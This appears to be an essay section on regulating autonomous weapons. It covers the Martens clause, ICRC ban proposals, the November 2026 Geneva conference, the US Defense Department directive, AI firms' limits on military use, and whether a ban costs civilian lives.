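The Martens clause is the main legal route from a shared intuition to a rule. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on how to treat civilians who took up arms against an occupying army. Fyodor Martens, a lawyer in the Russian delegation, proposed a statement that people would keep some protection even where the new treaty had no rule. The modern version, in Additional Protocol I, keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles derived from custom, from "the principles of humanity" and from "the dictates of public conscience".

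Lawyers disagree about the legal force of the Martens Clause. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies, so the lack of a treaty against a weapon doesn't make the weapon lawful. On a broader reading, judges should use humanity and public conscience to interpret unclear rules. On the broadest, a weapon that offends the public conscience is unlawful even if no other rule forbids it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with fast-changing military technology, but it did not conclude that the clause outlawed nuclear weapons in all circumstances. The clause alone is therefore unlikely to outlaw autonomous drones.

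Human Rights Watch argued in *Heed the Call* (2018) that fully autonomous weapons would violate the clause, partly because opinion polls show that most people oppose them. The word "public" supports this use of polls, since a conscience shared only by diplomats and lawyers would hardly be public. The philosopher Peter Asaro, who also opposes the weapons, argued in 2016 that conscience is not the same as opinion. He thought a society works out its conscience through public discussion, scholarship, art and collective action as well as private reflection. Horowitz found that support for the weapons rises when they seem more necessary, which gives critics another reason to doubt that polls measure a settled public conscience.

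Asaro's distinction between opinion and conscience seems right. People can form an opinion in ten seconds, but a judgment of conscience usually requires having considered the opposing reasons. Most polls don't ask whether people would still object if the machine killed fewer civilians, and a clause meant to protect civilians should not depend on answers that ignore them. A better test would gather ordinary citizens from several countries, let them question officers, engineers and survivors of attacks, and then ask whether they wanted a ban. If most still did, that would be much stronger evidence of a public conscience.

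The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3 in December 2024 and 164 to 6 a year later, according to *The machines must not choose who dies* (Owuamanam, 2026). These votes show widespread concern among governments, but a government can vote for a resolution without agreeing to give up a weapon.

The ICRC uses the clause cautiously. In a March 2026 paper, it warned that without clear limits, future practice could undermine the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience (ICRC, 2026). In its October 2025 position paper, it sets both the clause and ethics aside and argues from the ordinary rules on whom and what armies may attack. This is sensible, because the ICRC can argue from those rules without first establishing agreement about what the public thinks.

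### What the Red Cross wants to prohibit

The ICRC does not want to ban all autonomous weapons. According to Al-Monitor (2026), one of its officials named two categories it considers most unacceptable: weapons whose effects their operators cannot adequately predict, and weapons that directly target human beings. The objection to the first is about reliability. The ICRC objects to the second on ethical grounds and to protect civilians and fighters who are out of the battle.

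In its August 2026 working paper on the contents of a treaty, written for the final session of the expert talks, the ICRC (2026) asks for a ban on systems "designed or used to target humans directly". It also asks states to restrict the targets of other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars.

The reported attacks in Ukraine show why the second restriction, which limits targets to military objects, matters. A ban on targeting humans would cover the ten drones near Chasiv Yar if the account of them is true. Their maker told an interviewer, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" (quoted in Castellanos-Jankiewicz). But the ban might not cover the drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, because its software was searching for propane tanks. The second restriction would cover that drone, since a propane tank at a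 petrol station is not military by nature. If states adopted only the ban on targeting humans, which matches the intuition, their rules might not cover the attack with the best-documented civilian deaths.

Neither rule would change much of what armies already do. The ICRC says they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as missiles and radars, mostly where there are no civilians, and nearly always with a person who can intervene. Mines are the main exception. The ICRC also sees armies using the weapons against more types of target and in more situations, so a ban will probably be more disruptive the longer states wait.

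*Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's law blog on 3 December 2026, called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It based the ban on the principle that machines should not decide who lives or dies, whatever their error rates. This wording is hard to reconcile with the October 2025 paper, which states that a human always makes the decision to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. If that is true, the objection should be to a human decision to kill people without knowing who they will be. The ban could stay the same, but its supporters would have to explain why this is worse than firing artillery at a trench.

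Owuamanam, a Jesuit and aid worker who has worked in conflict areas in Nigeria, sets reliability aside and argues that the decision to end a life "requires a conscience", and that talk of thresholds and acceptable risk hides what is being decided. This is an objection of principle, but Owuamanam also compares autonomous weapons with poison, which, the post argues, states banned because its users cannot predict or contain whom it kills. That argument depends on unpredictability, so it would not apply to a sufficiently predictable machine.

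The ban on poison can support the principle in another way, because it also covers poisoned weapons. A poisoned bullet hits the same man as an ordinary one, so the law already forbids some ways of killing a legitimate target even when they endanger nobody else. Owuamanam's other precedent, the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, is better. Most soldiers would presumably rather lose their sight than their lives, yet states banned a weapon meant to blind while allowing rifles meant to kill, so they did not decide by counting deaths. However, few armies thought they needed blinding lasers, so the ban doesn't show that states would give up a weapon they expect to win battles with.

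### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for over a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. Before the review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to a binding instrument, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

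The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposed wording was weakened. The account is detailed but not neutral, since Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants binding rules. By Thursday evening, "consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol". At about two on Saturday morning, delegates were considering a proposal to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions", but the instrument no longer had to be binding. Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By half past three, the phrase had been removed and "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate".

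A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only at the end whether it should be binding. The Swiss presidency of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the result a significant achievement but also, as ABC News reports, a glass "half full or half empty".

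Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing law of war governs autonomous weapons. Russia's argument is partly correct, and the ICRC agrees that existing law imposes strict limits. But the law doesn't specify how much doubt forbids an attack or what checks are feasible, so each army answers these questions for itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz goes further, arguing that because international law governs human decisions, it fails to capture what these machines do.

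Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now work outside the CCW. A group of states did this in 1997, when they wrote their own treaty banning anti-personnel mines after CCW talks had produced only restrictions. The United States, Russia and China never joined it, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because of the threat from Russia. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could begin without the major military powers, but it would not bind the states most likely to use them, and its members might leave when they felt they needed the weapons.

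### The American directive

American policy comes closest to a burden of proof. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It neither requires a person to authorise each attack nor forbids weapons that target people. A commander who chooses the area, time and kind of target may have exercised an appropriate level of judgment before the weapon finds anyone.

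Under the 2023 text, senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces use them. The text exempts some systems, including supervised defences against missiles, and the deputy secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. Developers must test the weapons under realistic conditions. A weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the attack or get the operator's input before continuing. This requires something like factual doubt, though only about the limits of the mission.

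The directive's burden of proof has two weaknesses. The directive doesn't specify how safe a weapon has to be, or compared with what, and the department that wants the weapon also judges whether it has passed. The directive is also a policy, not a law, so a later secretary can change it without asking Congress.

### Why AI companies refuse or allow such uses

In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of its Claude models. The company refused to drop two restrictions, one on mass surveillance of Americans and one on fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a public statement that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He added that such weapons might be critical for national defence, and that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable.

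This reason concerns reliability. Someone who thought that a machine should never decide who dies would not offer to help make the weapons more reliable. By contrast, Anthropic objected to surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and better software would not make it less of one. Amodei also wrote that without proper oversight, the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained troops. The natural reading is that the machines do not yet perform well enough, though it could also be read as a point of principle.

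Amodei gave a different kind of reason in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay published that January. An army of drones needs the cooperation of very few people, so a small group could use it to seize power, even in a democracy. This resembles Renic and Schwarz's point that soldiers' reluctance can get in the way of a massacre. Amodei's reason does not depend on error rates, and a more reliable drone would be more dangerous in this respect because it would carry out its orders better. He concludes that democracies need strong safeguards on the weapons, not that they should do without them.

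OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon at the end of the same month. It called the use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons a "red line", but the contract language it published forbids its models from independently directing such weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require a human to approve each attack, this ban may rule out little. OpenAI also said it would supply its models only through the cloud and not install them on devices such as drones, which is a stronger, technical safeguard.

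In 2018, after its employees protested, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people. It removed the pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to protect national security.

An objection based on reliability no longer applies once the machine is reliable enough, and AI is improving quickly. If the companies' restrictions rest mainly on reliability, people who hold the intuition as a principle should not expect those restrictions to last long.

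### Whether refusing a safer weapon costs lives

Suppose an army has the machine in the example and has proved the machine's record. A ban would then force the army to send human crews, and three more people would die in every 100 attacks. They would die for a principle about how people may be killed, which they never accepted and which may not benefit them. Villagers asked beforehand would have good reason to choose the machine. The army's own crews would also be in danger, and the count of eight against five doesn't include them.

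The law of war seems to support the same conclusion. Attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, so a commander might have a duty to use an autonomous weapon that was clearly safer for civilians, and a ban would forbid its use. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the American arms company Anduril, has often asked what is morally superior about a landmine that cannot tell a school bus from a tank. A ban would also take a precise weapon away from careful armies that obeyed it, while a government that intends to kill civilians could keep building its own in secret, since the difference between a piloted drone and an autonomous one may be a few lines of code.

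This is a powerful argument, and someone who supports a ban purely on principle has to accept its conclusion that more people may die because of that principle. Stating that wars are terrible anyway, or that the enemy is worse, is not an adequate answer.

The best reply is that the argument assumes the proven record. No army has published figures like these for a weapon that targets people, so the three lives are so far a forecast by people who want to build the weapon. The forecast also concerns a single attack by a careful army, while a treaty has to cover every owner and every attack. According to Owuamanam, armed drones have spread from fewer than ten countries in 2010 to more than forty, and over 65 armed groups now have drones of some kind. At the rates in the example, careful armies would save 300 people if they replaced their crews with machines in 10,000 attacks, but one massacre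 that soldiers would have refused to carry out could kill as many.

Owuamanam shares Heller's worry that autonomous weapons make war easier to start, and adds that most of their victims will live in countries that cannot build them. An increase in wars would be a larger version of the doubling in the example.

The reply works only if a ban would keep the weapons from the people who would misuse them. A ban could not stop Russia from building them, but it could make them harder to buy. The treaty on mines helped discourage the trade even among states that never signed it, and even though mines are simple to make. It is uncertain how far autonomous drones would follow this pattern, because their parts are ordinary cameras and computers that nobody will ban.

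Much of the disagreement is therefore about predictions of who will own the weapons and how often they will use them, which the intuition can't settle. A burden of proof handles this uncertainty better than a permanent ban or automatic permission, but an army cannot prove that a weapon spares civilians in a town without at some point using it in one. It could start with simulations, then have the weapon pick targets without firing while human crews make every decision, and compare the two records. The weapon's mistakes would then count as evidence against it before they killed anyone.
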